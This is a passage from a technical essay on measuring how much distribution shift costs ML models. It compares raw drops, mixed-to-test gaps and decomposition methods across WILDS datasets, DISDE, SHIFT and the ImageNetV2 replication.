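| Manhattan, Kansas, 12 May 2017 | 73.6 | 52.7 | 20.9 | 24.4 |
| Saskatoon, Canada, June 2018 | 78.3 | 77.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Local training data helped the European model slightly more in Kansas than in Maricopa, even though the raw drop was largest in Maricopa, where the photographs have harsh contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves. The raw drop therefore doesn't reliably identify the fields where the model most needs local data.

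**RxRx1.** The model classifies microscope images of human cells by which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. The shift is to new experimental batches, where small differences in temperature or chemical concentration change how cells look. The raw drop is smaller than the mixed-to-test gap. Koh and colleagues attribute the higher mixed-to-test score mainly to the mix of cell types. The model does better on HUVEC, a common type, and worse on U2OS, a rare one, and the held-out P images contain slightly less HUVEC and slightly more U2OS.

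This explanation fits the direction of the 3.9-point gap between the two unshifted scores, 35.9% and 39.8%, but can't account for all of it. HUVEC makes up 16 of the 33 training batches and 7 of the 14 test batches, while U2OS makes up 3 of the 33 and 1 of the 14. Even a model that was always right on the other cell types and always wrong on U2OS would score only 2 points higher on the test mix than on the training mix. The rest of the gap may come from some batches being cleaner than others, since 14 batches are too few to average out such differences. Whatever the cause, the test batches were easier, so the raw drop understated how much unfamiliar batches reduce accuracy.

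**Camelyon17.** The model decides whether a small patch of a tissue slide contains tumour, and half the patches do. Three hospitals supplied the training slides, and the test hospital supplied ten slides. Koh and colleagues moved one of those ten into training and tested on the other nine. The moved slide added about 5,000 patches to some 300,000 and raised accuracy on the nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, although results varied a lot between training runs. Training on more slides from the test hospital would probably raise accuracy further, so 11.9 points probably underestimates the accuracy lost to the shift. If so, the 10.3-point difference between the two unshifted scores overestimates the difference in difficulty.

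Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its slides looked the most different from those of the other hospitals. Accuracy was 84.9% on the hospital they used for tuning, which the model had not trained on either.

**FMoW** is a satellite land-use dataset whose test photographs are later than its training photographs. The score is accuracy in the worst region. Mixing in later photographs reduces the gap from 26.0 to 16.3 points.

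The 26-point raw drop in worst-region accuracy is between two different regions. The worst region was Europe on the earlier photographs, at about 58%, and Africa on the later ones, at 32.3%. Africa scored 69.1% on the earlier photographs, so its own drop was 36.8 points. A user interested in Africa would need that figure and, for comparison, the mixed-trained model's accuracy in Africa. Averaged over all photographs, the raw drop was only 6.7 points and the mixed-to-test gap was 4.4.

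**PovertyMap.** The model estimates household wealth in African villages from satellite images, and the shift is to countries it has not trained on. The score is the lower of two correlations between estimated and surveyed wealth, one for urban places and one for rural places. Across all places together, the correlation fell from 0.82 in the old countries to 0.78 in the new ones. A model trained on a sample from every country had a correlation of 0.83 in both groups, so the new countries were evidently no harder.

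### Comparing the average with the worst group

Two WILDS datasets have groups too small to train on separately, so Koh and colleagues compare the worst groups with the average.

In CivilComments, a model labels online comments as toxic or not. The comments are grouped by which of eight identities they mention, such as Muslim or female, and by whether they are toxic, which makes 16 groups. Average accuracy was 92.2%, and accuracy in the worst group was 56.0%. Comments mentioning a Black identity make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train a good model on those comments alone.

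Better-balanced training data may not close the whole 36-point gap. People may disagree more often about whether comments mentioning a particular identity are toxic, which would limit any model's score on those comments. Toxic comments are also a minority, and the model gets them wrong more often whichever identity they mention. Training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments did close some of the gap, raising accuracy on the worst group to 69.2%.

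The task in the Amazon dataset is to predict the star rating of a product review. The shifted score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the model does worse on only a tenth of reviewers. This was 53.8%, against an average of 71.9%. Even if the model were equally accurate for every reviewer, chance variation with 75 reviews per person would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, producing more than a third of the 18-point gap.

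The Amazon reviewers in the test set are also new to the model, but this has a much smaller effect. The 10th-percentile accuracy was 57.3% for reviewers the model had trained on, about 3.5 points higher than for new reviewers. Most of the gap comes from variation between reviewers, which is present in both groups.

### Shuffling the data

OGB-MolPCBA contains about 438,000 molecules, and the task is to predict their activity in 128 laboratory tests. Chemists group molecules by scaffold, the core structure they share. The training set contains the largest scaffold groups. Every molecule in the shifted test set has a scaffold of its own, so it is impossible to train on some molecules from a test scaffold and test on the others.

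Koh and colleagues instead pooled all the molecules and split them at random, keeping the training set the same size. Average precision, which measures how well the model ranks active molecules above inactive ones, was 34.4% with the random split and 27.2% with the scaffold split.

Both the training data and the test data change in this comparison. Koh and colleagues argue that the two test sets are probably similar in difficulty, because the proportion of active molecules is nearly the same in both. They think the 7.2-point gap underestimates the effect of the shift. A random test set still includes many molecules whose scaffold appears nowhere in training, so the "unshifted" score already reflects some of the shift.

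### A disparity that training data did not fix

In New York's stop-and-frisk records, a model's low score for one group wasn't caused by too little training data from that group, even though that often looks like the cause of such a score. Police stopped pedestrians on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the model predicts whether a person had one from what the officer could observe beforehand. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the policy as discriminatory, used the records as a realistic example of data shaped by biased policing.

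WILDS compared a model trained on one group with a model trained on an equally large sample of everyone. It set each model's threshold to find 60% of all weapons, then measured precision, the share of flagged people who had a weapon.

| Group tested | Trained on everyone | Trained on this group only |
|---|---|---|
| Black pedestrians | 0.135 | 0.131 |
| Pedestrians in the Bronx | 0.075 | 0.074 |

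When the model trained on everyone, its precision was 0.362 for White pedestrians and lower for Black pedestrians. Training only on Black pedestrians did not narrow this gap, so distribution shift did not cause it. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, perhaps because of how the police chose whom to stop. Among people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon, Black people were five times less likely than White people to have one. That alone would lower precision for Black pedestrians, because more of the people the model flags would have no weapon.

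The result for the Bronx is more convincing than the result for Black pedestrians. About 64% of the stops in the full training set were of Black pedestrians, so a sample of all stops already came mostly from that group, and there was little shift to remove. Only about 29% of the stops were in the Bronx, so training on the Bronx alone more than tripled the number of relevant examples, but it still did not help.

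The raw drop is a poor way to find such null cases. BDD100K is a set of photographs taken from cars, and the model has to say which kinds of object appear in each one. Koh and colleagues left it out of WILDS after train-to-train comparisons showed little or no drop. A model trained on New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California, and performance rose slightly when they tested only on photographs taken outside daylight hours. By their own argument, these figures cannot rule out that the shift lowered performance, because the shifted test photographs might have been easier.

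In the WILDS experiments with Amazon product categories, the raw drop in score understated the effect of the shift. A model trained on reviews of books, films, kitchenware and electronics scored 75.4% on new reviews in those categories and 75.2% on clothing reviews, a drop of 0.2 points. A model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on clothing, so the loss due to the shift was 7.8 points.

Shifts over time produced small gaps in a test-to-test comparison. Models trained on Amazon reviews from the same years as the test reviews scored at most 1.1 points higher than models trained on older reviews. On Yelp, the difference was about 3 points.

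### Why ENCODE was left out

The most complicated case is ENCODE, a genomics dataset that records where certain proteins bind to DNA in different types of human cell. The task is to predict binding in a cell type the model has not seen. Koh and colleagues studied two proteins, MAX and JUND, and had enough data for test-to-test comparisons, so all three figures are available. The scores below are average precision, in per cent.

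| Protein and test cells | P to P | P to Q | Q to Q | Raw drop | Shift cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX, liver | 68.3 | 45.0 | 57.6 | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| MAX, K562 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 75.9 | −4.4 | 12.3 |
| MAX, HepG2 | 62.1 | 68.4 | 68.4 | −6.3 | 0.0 |
| JUND, average over cell types | 54.1 | 42.9 | 62.4 | 11.2 | 19.5 |

The shift reduces performance by almost the same amount on liver and on K562, a laboratory cell line. But the raw drop makes the loss on liver look severe and makes K562 look like an improvement. The liver data came from a human donor and are noisier than data from most laboratory cell lines. A study that used only the raw drop could have reached either conclusion, depending on which cells it tested.

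Koh and colleagues nevertheless decided against using ENCODE as a benchmark. On JUND, models trained on several cell types averaged 54.1% on those types, while models trained and tested on a single type averaged 62.4%. The model or its inputs were evidently too limited to cover all the cell types together. A new training method for robustness would be unlikely to fix that, so ENCODE would have been a poor test of such methods.

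The scores were also hard to interpret. Q-to-Q precision for JUND ranged from 31.1% to 76.0% depending on the cell type, and training was unstable. When liver was the test type for MAX, the training runs that did better on the tuning cells tended to do worse on liver, so choosing a model by its tuning score would have favored the worse ones.

### Training sets of unequal size

In the Amazon category experiments, the P-trained model had a million reviews, but the models trained on some categories had far fewer, which put them at a disadvantage. Koh and colleagues found modest gaps or none in most categories and declined to conclude that the shifts were harmless. ENCODE has the same problem, because each Q-trained model learned from one cell type, while the P-trained models for MAX learned from six. The performance losses due to shift in the table above are therefore probably underestimates.

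The simplest remedy is to cut the larger training set down to the size of the smaller one, as Koh and colleagues did with the stop-and-frisk records. The result then applies to models trained on that much data. If the smaller set has only a few hundred examples, both models may be too weak for us to infer much about a model trained on a million.

In a mixed-to-test comparison, researchers also have to choose whether Q examples replace P examples or are added to them. Replacing keeps the training set the same size, but if examples are added, part of any gain could come from having more data. This hardly matters for Camelyon17, where the added slide enlarged the training set by only 2%, but it would matter if a researcher doubled the training set.

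### What a mixture leaves out

Koh and colleagues warn that a mixed-trained model may score below one trained only on Q, because it also has to fit P. The JUND results suggest that this can lower the score by several points, at least for a model that struggles to fit several domains. The share of Q also varies widely between the WILDS datasets, from about 2% in Camelyon17 to about half in FMoW, so a ranking of the datasets by mixed-to-test gap would partly reflect how many Q examples each mixture contained.

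The mixed-to-test gap can also be larger than the shift cost, because a mixture of P and Q is more varied than Q alone, and a model trained on it might beat one trained only on Q. For example, training on four Amazon product categories instead of books alone, with the same number of reviews, raised accuracy on most categories that neither model had seen, including from 77.6% to 80.9% on toys and games. The gap would still be a good guide to what adding Q data would achieve.

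Training with several shares of Q would help show which problem applies. If accuracy on Q is still rising steeply at the largest share, the gap is probably an underestimate.

### Held-out data that are too close to the training data

If the unshifted held-out examples are near-copies of training examples, the model can do well on them by memorizing the training examples, and the unshifted score will be too high. Memorization doesn't raise the shifted score, so both the raw drop and the mixed-to-test gap become too large. Several WILDS comparisons have this risk, and Koh and colleagues did not measure how much it affects the results.

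**Shared slides.** The held-out P patches in Camelyon17 come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Each patch is 96 pixels wide, and Koh and colleagues cut them every 32 pixels, so neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their area. Many held-out patches probably have such a neighbour in the training set. The 93.2% score may therefore be well above what the model would achieve on a new slide from a familiar hospital. The mixed-to-test comparison avoids this problem because all the patches from the slide moved into training were removed from the test set.

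**Shared wells.** In RxRx1, each treated group of cells sits in its own well on a plate, and the microscope photographs two separate spots in each well. Both unshifted scores come from training on one spot and testing on the other. Most treatments appear in only one well per batch, so a model can succeed by recognising an incidental feature of the well, such as how densely the cells grew, rather than the treatment's effect. Holding out whole wells would remove this shortcut, but it would leave most treatments with no training example from that batch. The 31 control conditions usually have four wells each per batch, so comparing the two ways of splitting on those would give some idea of how much the shortcut affects the scores.

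**Shared sessions.** GlobalWheat's mixed-to-test comparison splits each session's photographs randomly in half, so the model trains on photographs from the same field, day and camera as the test photographs. The European held-out photographs also share sessions with the training photographs. A model that learned from one day's photographs in Kansas might do less well on Kansas fields the following year, and the 63.3% score doesn't measure that.

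PovertyMap offers some evidence that how the data is split matters. Each satellite image covers a square almost seven kilometres wide, so images of neighbouring villages can overlap. The researchers who assembled the data made sure that no two splits shared overlapping images. Koh and colleagues split the images at random and found a much larger drop in performance on new countries than the earlier researchers had, which they attribute to the difference in splitting.

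Koh and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that memorising places becomes workable once enough villages have been surveyed. The argument is reasonable if the purpose is to fill gaps between surveyed villages, because a real user would have labelled neighbours to learn from. It would not justify the Camelyon17 split because, as they observe, nobody would in practice have labels for a random selection of patches on a slide and need predictions for the others.

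The training and held-out sets should therefore be split by the unit in which new data will arrive. Koh and colleagues did this well for other datasets. For iWildCam, they kept each burst of photographs together and held out whole days. For FMoW, they held out photographs of places that do not appear in training. Because all the cell types in ENCODE share the same DNA sequence, Koh and colleagues trained on some chromosomes and tested on others, for both familiar and new cell types.

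### A reference model trained without the shift

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, includes its unshifted comparison in the score. It studies models that predict where road users will move next, which a self-driving car needs to know. It creates three shifts from about 45,000 recorded traffic scenarios, each time holding out 15% of them as a test set. One test set has the scenarios with the most irrelevant road users, and those road users are then removed. Another has the scenarios with the highest safety-relevance scores, and the third has unusual road layouts, mostly long straight corridors.

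For each shift, they compare a model with a reference of the same design trained on a random 70% of all the scenarios. The two models have equally large training sets drawn from the same recordings, which removes several of the problems above. The comparison gives a "stability" score. For one error measure, it is

√[(reference error / model error on familiar data) × (reference error / model error on shifted data)]

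and the full score averages this over five error measures. A value of 1 means that the model does as well as its reference, and higher is better.

Navarro and colleagues score the reference model on its own randomly chosen held-out scenarios and never on the shifted test set. The weakness is that the two models are tested on different data, as in a train-to-train comparison.

This gives Wayformer, one of the models tested, an oddly high stability of 1.033 on the safety shift, as if the shift had done it no harm. On one error measure, the distance between a vehicle's true final position and the nearest of six predictions, Wayformer's error was 2.11 metres on familiar scenarios and 2.36 on the shifted ones, a rise of more than 11%. The reference's errors were 2.31 and 2.33 metres, so the stability on this measure is √(1.09 × 0.99), or 1.04. The loss on dangerous scenarios is outweighed by the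 gain on familiar ones, which probably became easier once the most dangerous had been taken out.

Stability was highest, at 1.194, for a deliberately simple model that ignores both the map and other traffic, tested on the road-layout shift. Its final-position error was 8.0 metres on familiar layouts and 7.7 on unusual ones, while its reference had errors of 10.6 and 10.7. Easy test scenarios can't explain this gap. The familiar and unusual layouts together make up the whole dataset, so a reference that matched the simple model on both would have had an error of about 8 metres on a random sample. The reference was evidently a worse model, most likely because of variation between training runs, since Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split.

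A fairer comparison would need little extra work. The random split put about 15% of the scenarios in its own test set, which should include roughly 1,000 of the 6,750 scenarios in each shifted test set. Neither model trained on these shared scenarios. Scoring both models on them, with the irrelevant road users removed where the benchmark requires it, would turn the stability score into a mixed-to-test comparison.

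## Breaking down the drop when retraining is impossible

A test-to-test or mixed-to-test comparison requires a second model trained on data from Q. A hospital that has bought a model and has only a few hundred labelled records of its own cannot train that second model. It can still evaluate the model it bought on labelled examples from both P and Q, and split the raw drop into parts that need different remedies.

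### Reweighting by group

Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of daytime photographs and 60% of night-time ones. Daytime photographs make up 80% of P but 50% of Q. Accuracy then falls from 84% on P to 75% on Q, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of photograph is unchanged.

To check for this, take the model's accuracy on each group in held-out P data and average the figures using Q's proportions. If the result matches the actual score on Q, the change in proportions is enough to explain the drop. If the actual score is lower, the rest of the drop happened within the groups. Write p and q for a group's share of each distribution, and a and b for the model's accuracy on that group in P and in Q. Summing over groups,

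raw drop = Σ (p − q)a + Σ q(a − b)

If accuracy on Q is 84% by day and 48% by night, the score on Q is 66%. Of the 18-point drop, 9 points come from the change in proportions and 9 from lower accuracy within the groups. This split depends on weighting the changes within groups by Q's proportions. Using P's proportions instead would attribute 10.8 points to the change in proportions and 7.2 to the changes within groups.

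The same arithmetic can show that an explanation accounts for too little of the drop, as it did for the mix of cell types in RxRx1. Groups can be based on any recorded attribute, including the correct label. But a dataset with dozens of features has too many combinations of values to treat each one as a group, and an image has far more.

### The DISDE method

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) replaces the groups with the whole input x. Its method, DISDE, is meant for cases where there is enough labelled Q data to test a model but not to train one.

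Write R_P(x) for the model's expected error on input x when the label comes from P, and R_Q(x) for the same when the label comes from Q. These can be compared only at inputs that occur in both distributions. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution of inputs, S, whose density is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are the densities of x in P and Q. This is high where both are high and zero where either is zero. With E for an average over the inputs of the distribution named, the rise in error is

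E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

On the right, from left to right, are:

- the *familiar-inputs term*, which is large if Q has more of the inputs that the model already found hard in P;
- the *changed-relation term*, which is large if the same inputs now have labels that the model gets wrong more often;
- the *new-inputs term*, which is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in Q but rare or absent in P.

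In another version of the photograph example, the model has the same accuracies by day and night, but Q is 40% daytime, 40% night and 20% snow scenes. P has no snow scenes, and the model gets 36% of those in Q right.

| Inputs from | Labels from | Day / night / snow | Accuracy | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 80 / 20 / 0 | 84 | |
| S | P | 67 / 33 / 0 | 80 | 4 (familiar inputs) |
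| S | Q | 67 / 33 / 0 | 72 | 8 (changed relation) |
| Q | Q | 40 / 40 / 20 | 60 | 12 (new inputs) |

Only 6 of the last 12 points come from snow. The other 6 come from the further rise in night scenes, which P already included. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is often safer to add them together.

Nobody has a sample from S, so the method weights the examples from P and Q to resemble one:

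1. Train a *domain classifier* to tell from the input alone whether an example came from P or Q. Write π(x) for its estimated probability that x came from Q.
2. If there are equally many examples from each, give each P example the weight π(x) and each Q example the weight 1 − π(x). If a share α of the examples came from Q, divide both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)).
3. Take the weighted average error of the P examples, which estimates E_S[R_P], and of the Q examples, which estimates E_S[R_Q].
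4. Subtract to get the three terms, and repeat the calculation on resampled data to get standard errors.

In the example, a perfect domain classifier would give snow scenes π = 1 and therefore a weight of zero.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data, where a model predicts whether a person has a job. They built each shift themselves, so they knew what result the method should give.

| P, then Q | Accuracy on Q | Familiar inputs | Changed relation | New inputs |
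|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, then Maryland | 61% | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| People up to 25, then all ages | 66% | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25, then all ages | 69% | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The standard errors range from about 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the term and the estimation method. In the first row's experiment, Cai and colleagues hid each person's education from the model. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of employment in the two states. The method attributed most of the drop to the changed-relation term. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

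The method also correctly attributed the drop to the inputs in both age examples, but it was a less clear guide to the remedy. In the last row, giving more weight to the older people already in the training data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the largest term was the one for new inputs, which would suggest collecting more data. A developer would have had to look at the training data to see that it already included older people.

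DISDE works only for scores that average over individual examples, so it cannot break down a drop in macro F1 or worst-region accuracy, the main metrics for iWildCam and FMoW respectively.

### Finding the subgroups and variables responsible

An average drop can hide a much larger one for some people. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, look for such subgroups with a framework called SHIFT. It uses a two-way formula, which is the group formula above with inputs in place of groups:

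E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_Q[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_Q[R_Q − R_P]

The drop has two parts, the effect of the change in inputs and the effect of the change in the relation between inputs and labels. This formula doesn't use a shared distribution, so it needs R_P at every input in Q. Where P has few similar examples, R_P has to be extrapolated.

The user chooses a tolerance, τ, and a minimum subgroup size, ε. SHIFT then tests two null hypotheses: that the changed inputs raise the error by no more than τ in any subgroup of at least size ε, and that the changed relation raises it by no more than τ in any such subgroup. SHIFT uses half of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the other half to test whether the rise in error there exceeds τ. For the changed relation, the candidate subgroup consists of the inputs where the predicted rise exceeds τ. The test needs separate data because a search through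 enough subgroups will find one that looks bad by chance. Singh and colleagues recommend setting ε so that a subgroup has at least 100 examples.

If a test rejects its hypothesis, a second stage looks for variables that could explain the result. The null hypothesis in this stage is that a change involving only the chosen variables explains the decay, and SHIFT flags the variables for which it cannot reject this. A small sample therefore tends to produce more flags, so flagged variables are better treated as possible explanations than as confirmed ones.

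In one case study, the model predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 6.1 points lower at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of ability to pay, than at the academic hospital that supplied the training data. SHIFT found a subgroup, 41.8% of the safety-net patients, in which accuracy fell by 15.4 points. It flagged the number of emergency visits most strongly for both kinds of change. Singh and colleagues checked the records and found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup. Retraining on the safety-net data might also have raised accuracy, but it would not have revealed the fault in the data.

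*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measures how much each variable contributes instead of testing the variables. It first splits the drop into the effects of changes in baseline variables such as age and sex, in the other inputs given those, and in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. This resembles the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since 1973 to explain income gaps. For each of the last two parts, it then measures how much each variable helps explain why the drop is larger for some kinds of people than for others. This measure is a Shapley value, the variable's average contribution when added to every possible set of the others.

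For example, the accuracy of a readmission model trained on general patients fell from 70% to 53% on heart-failure patients, mainly because the inputs differed. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two populations, so comparing averages did little to identify the cause. The Shapley values singled out two diagnoses, both related to drug use or mental health. Clinicians found this plausible, because more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

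Three teams have analysed models that predict who has public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and tested in Louisiana. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used DISDE and attributed 62% of a 16.5-point drop to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Feng and colleagues also found that a changed relation was the main cause of their 18-point drop, and ranked income as the most important variable. Singh and colleagues found that changes in the inputs and in the relation both reduced performance, and that demographic variables could explain both effects. The last two results conflict less than they seem to, because Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as baseline variables and so gave them no Shapley values. The split between the two kinds of change looks fairly stable across methods, but how much of the drop is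 attributed to a particular variable depends on how the analyst set up the question.

### Images and text

Individual pixels are poor explanatory variables, so methods for images and text usually work on an *embedding*, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an input. Singh and colleagues applied the first stage of SHIFT to embeddings of the CivilComments data, taking comments that mention women as Q and the rest as P. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on Q, but the tests found a subgroup whose accuracy fell by more than 5 points because the inputs had changed (p = 0.00). They found no evidence that the relation between inputs and labels had changed (p = 0.83). Comments in the subgroup tended to be about politics, race and identity.

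Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, identify the type of shift without labels from Q. Their method estimates how common the disease is in the new images and resamples the old ones to match. If the embeddings of the two sets then look alike, only the prevalence has changed. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, perhaps because of a new scanner. The method does not measure how many accuracy points were lost to the shift, and without labels it cannot detect a change in a hospital's diagnostic criteria.

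Roschewitz and colleagues also found that, with 250 mammography exams, comparing the diagnostic model's outputs detected 25% of scanner changes. Comparing embeddings detected at least 80%, except when the embeddings came from an untrained network.

A newer method directly measures how the relation between inputs and labels changed. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains one classifier to guess which dataset an example came from using the input alone, and another using the input and the label. The measure is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's. If the label helps with the guess, inputs that look the same must have different labels in the two datasets. When the inputs have the same distribution and each has one definite label, the measure divided by ln 2 equals the share of inputs whose label changed. That share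 does not translate into accuracy points, because a changed label does not lower accuracy on inputs the model already got wrong.

### Overlap, features and labels

All of these methods work poorly if P and Q have few inputs in common. Cai and colleagues state that DISDE is invalid if they have none. If they have a few, the changed-relation term describes only a small part of the data. The labels on the snow scenes, for example, might follow a new convention, but P has no snow scenes to compare them with, so DISDE attributes all the errors on them to new inputs. Oda's measure has a similar limit. Its maximum possible value falls as the datasets become easier to tell apart by their inputs, so a low value may mean only that there was little to compare.

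The domain classifier provides a partial check. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that if every input has at least a probability η of coming from each of two groups, no classifier can tell the groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η. So if a domain classifier is right 98% of the time, η is at most 2%. Low accuracy proves much less. In the example above, with equal numbers of photographs from P and Q, the best possible domain classifier would be right only 70% of the time, even though P has no snow scenes.

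D'Amour and colleagues also show that overlap is harder to achieve with more features, but leaving features out can make the relation appear to change, as leaving out education did in Maryland. Liu and colleagues had a similar result with income prediction. A model trained in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and DISDE attributed 89% of this to a changed relation. Adding a feature for how well people speak English cut the drop to 2.1 points. In 87.2% of the 169 pairs of places or periods with drops of more than 8 points, the changed relation accounted for over half of the drop. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the reason, and expect such changes to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what is needed to determine the label.

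With images, the result depends on the embedding. Cai and colleagues compared two models on the FMoW satellite photographs, using each model's own embedding. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other with DANN, which trains the embedding to make P and Q hard to tell apart.

| Training | Familiar inputs | Changed relation | New inputs | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
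| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

The photographs and labels were the same in both cases, so the 5.29 points are not evidence that the correct label for a given photograph had changed. DANN had made the embeddings of the two sets more alike, but similar embeddings then corresponded to different land uses. This helps explain why DANN brought no improvement, but it isn't a fact about the satellite data.

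Label errors can also look like a changed relation. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task, and annotators flip a random 10% of the labels in Q. Its measured accuracy falls to 82%, and DISDE would put all 8 points in the changed-relation term. Oda's measure likewise detected the change when 10% of the labels in a set of small photographs were deliberately corrupted at random. It is worth having the same people relabel a sample from both P and Q before concluding that the true relation has changed.

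### Why the terms do not give the shift cost

The terms sum to the raw drop, so they still include any difference in difficulty between P and Q. The shift cost compares the model with one trained on Q, and analyzing a single fixed model can't show how well that other model would do.

In the day-and-night example, the change in proportions explained the whole fall from 84% to 75%, but the same breakdown is consistent with different shift costs. If night scenes are hard just because they are dark, a model trained on Q might also score 90% by day and 60% by night, and the shift cost would be zero. If the first model did badly at night because it had seen too few night scenes, a model trained on Q might score 72% on them and 81% overall, for a shift cost of 6 points.

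A large changed-relation term also doesn't show whether the drop is shift cost or difficulty. The randomly flipped labels would hurt a model trained on Q about as much, so the 8 points would mostly be difficulty. If the annotators had instead followed a new, consistent rule, a model trained on Q could learn it, and the shift cost might be close to 8 points.

Liu and colleagues therefore separately report the relative regret, which is the P-trained model's error on Q divided by the lowest error that a model of the same type can achieve on Q, minus one. It expresses the shift cost as a ratio, and estimating it requires training data from Q.

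The shift cost does not show whether the relation between inputs and labels changed. Oda trained a model on each of two artificial datasets and tested each model on the other's data. As the datasets' inputs moved apart, a score based on the extra error rose from 0.001 to 0.346, although the correct label for any given input never changed. Oda considers this a flaw in using swapped models to detect a changed relation. But for deciding whether to collect data from Q, the shift cost should include those extra errors, because training on Q could remove them.

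## Drawing a fresh test set from the same distribution: the ImageNetV2 case

The raw drop depends on the score on held-out P data, which may be too high on a popular benchmark. Researchers try many designs, keep the ones that score best on the test set, and build on each other's successful designs. After years of this, the surviving designs may suit those particular test images better than other images from the same source, even though nobody trained on the test set. This is called adaptive overfitting. One way to check for it is to collect a second test set from the same distribution, which nobody has tuned on.

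In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 very small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and, for neural networks, by 10 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images. Most of the evidence suggests that accuracy fell because the new images were harder, rather than because of overfitting, which had seemed the likely cause after researchers had used both datasets heavily for almost a decade.

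### Repeating the collection

CIFAR-10's creators picked its images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures found by searching the web for about 75,000 nouns. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image to its search term and drew new images from the most common terms in nearly the same proportions. The proportions matter because the classes are odd mixtures, and the most common term in the airplane class is "stealth bomber". One researcher took the role of the original student labellers, and a second checked the choices. The resulting test set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) first reported that the accuracy of two standard designs, VGG and ResNet, fell from 93% on the original test set to about 85% on CIFAR-10.1.

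For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues copied the validation set, the 50,000 images on which most papers report accuracy.

1. They searched Flickr for each class name, mostly among photographs from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release. They sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's relevance ranking might itself use a model trained on ImageNet.
2. They showed the 208,145 candidates to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, in grids of 48. The workers selected every image that contained the named object. Each grid included some original validation images.
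3. For each image they computed the *selection frequency*, the share of workers who selected it. At least ten workers saw each image.
4. They drew ten images per class, then removed near-duplicates and wrong images by hand and drew replacements.

Recht et al. could not copy ImageNet's rule for accepting an image, because ImageNet's creators had not published the thresholds and the workers from 2010–2012 were no longer available, so they tried three rules. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 71%.

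| Version | Images drawn for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the original images | 73% | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | Ten images with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| TopImages | The ten images with the highest frequency | 93% | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the post-AlexNet networks tested. "ImageNetV2" usually means MatchedFrequency, as it does below.

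The review by hand raised accuracy by about 4 points overall, so it did not cause the drop. In one draft, for example, about half of the "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues, which were rarer in the original, so the reviewers replaced some of them.

### What the drop could consist of

| Test set | Model | Original | New | Drop | Rank, original to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
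| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 to 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 to 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, smallest version | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 34 to 34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 to 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 12.8 | 37 to 39 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 to 64 |

The model rankings hardly changed between the original and new test sets. No model moved more than four places among the 34 tested on CIFAR-10, or more than five among the 67 tested on ImageNet.

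Write T for the old test set and T′ for the new one, and P and P′ for the distributions they came from. If the replication had worked perfectly, P′ would equal P. Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three gaps:

A(T) − A(T′) = [A(T) − A(P)] + [A(P) − A(P′)] + [A(P′) − A(T′)]

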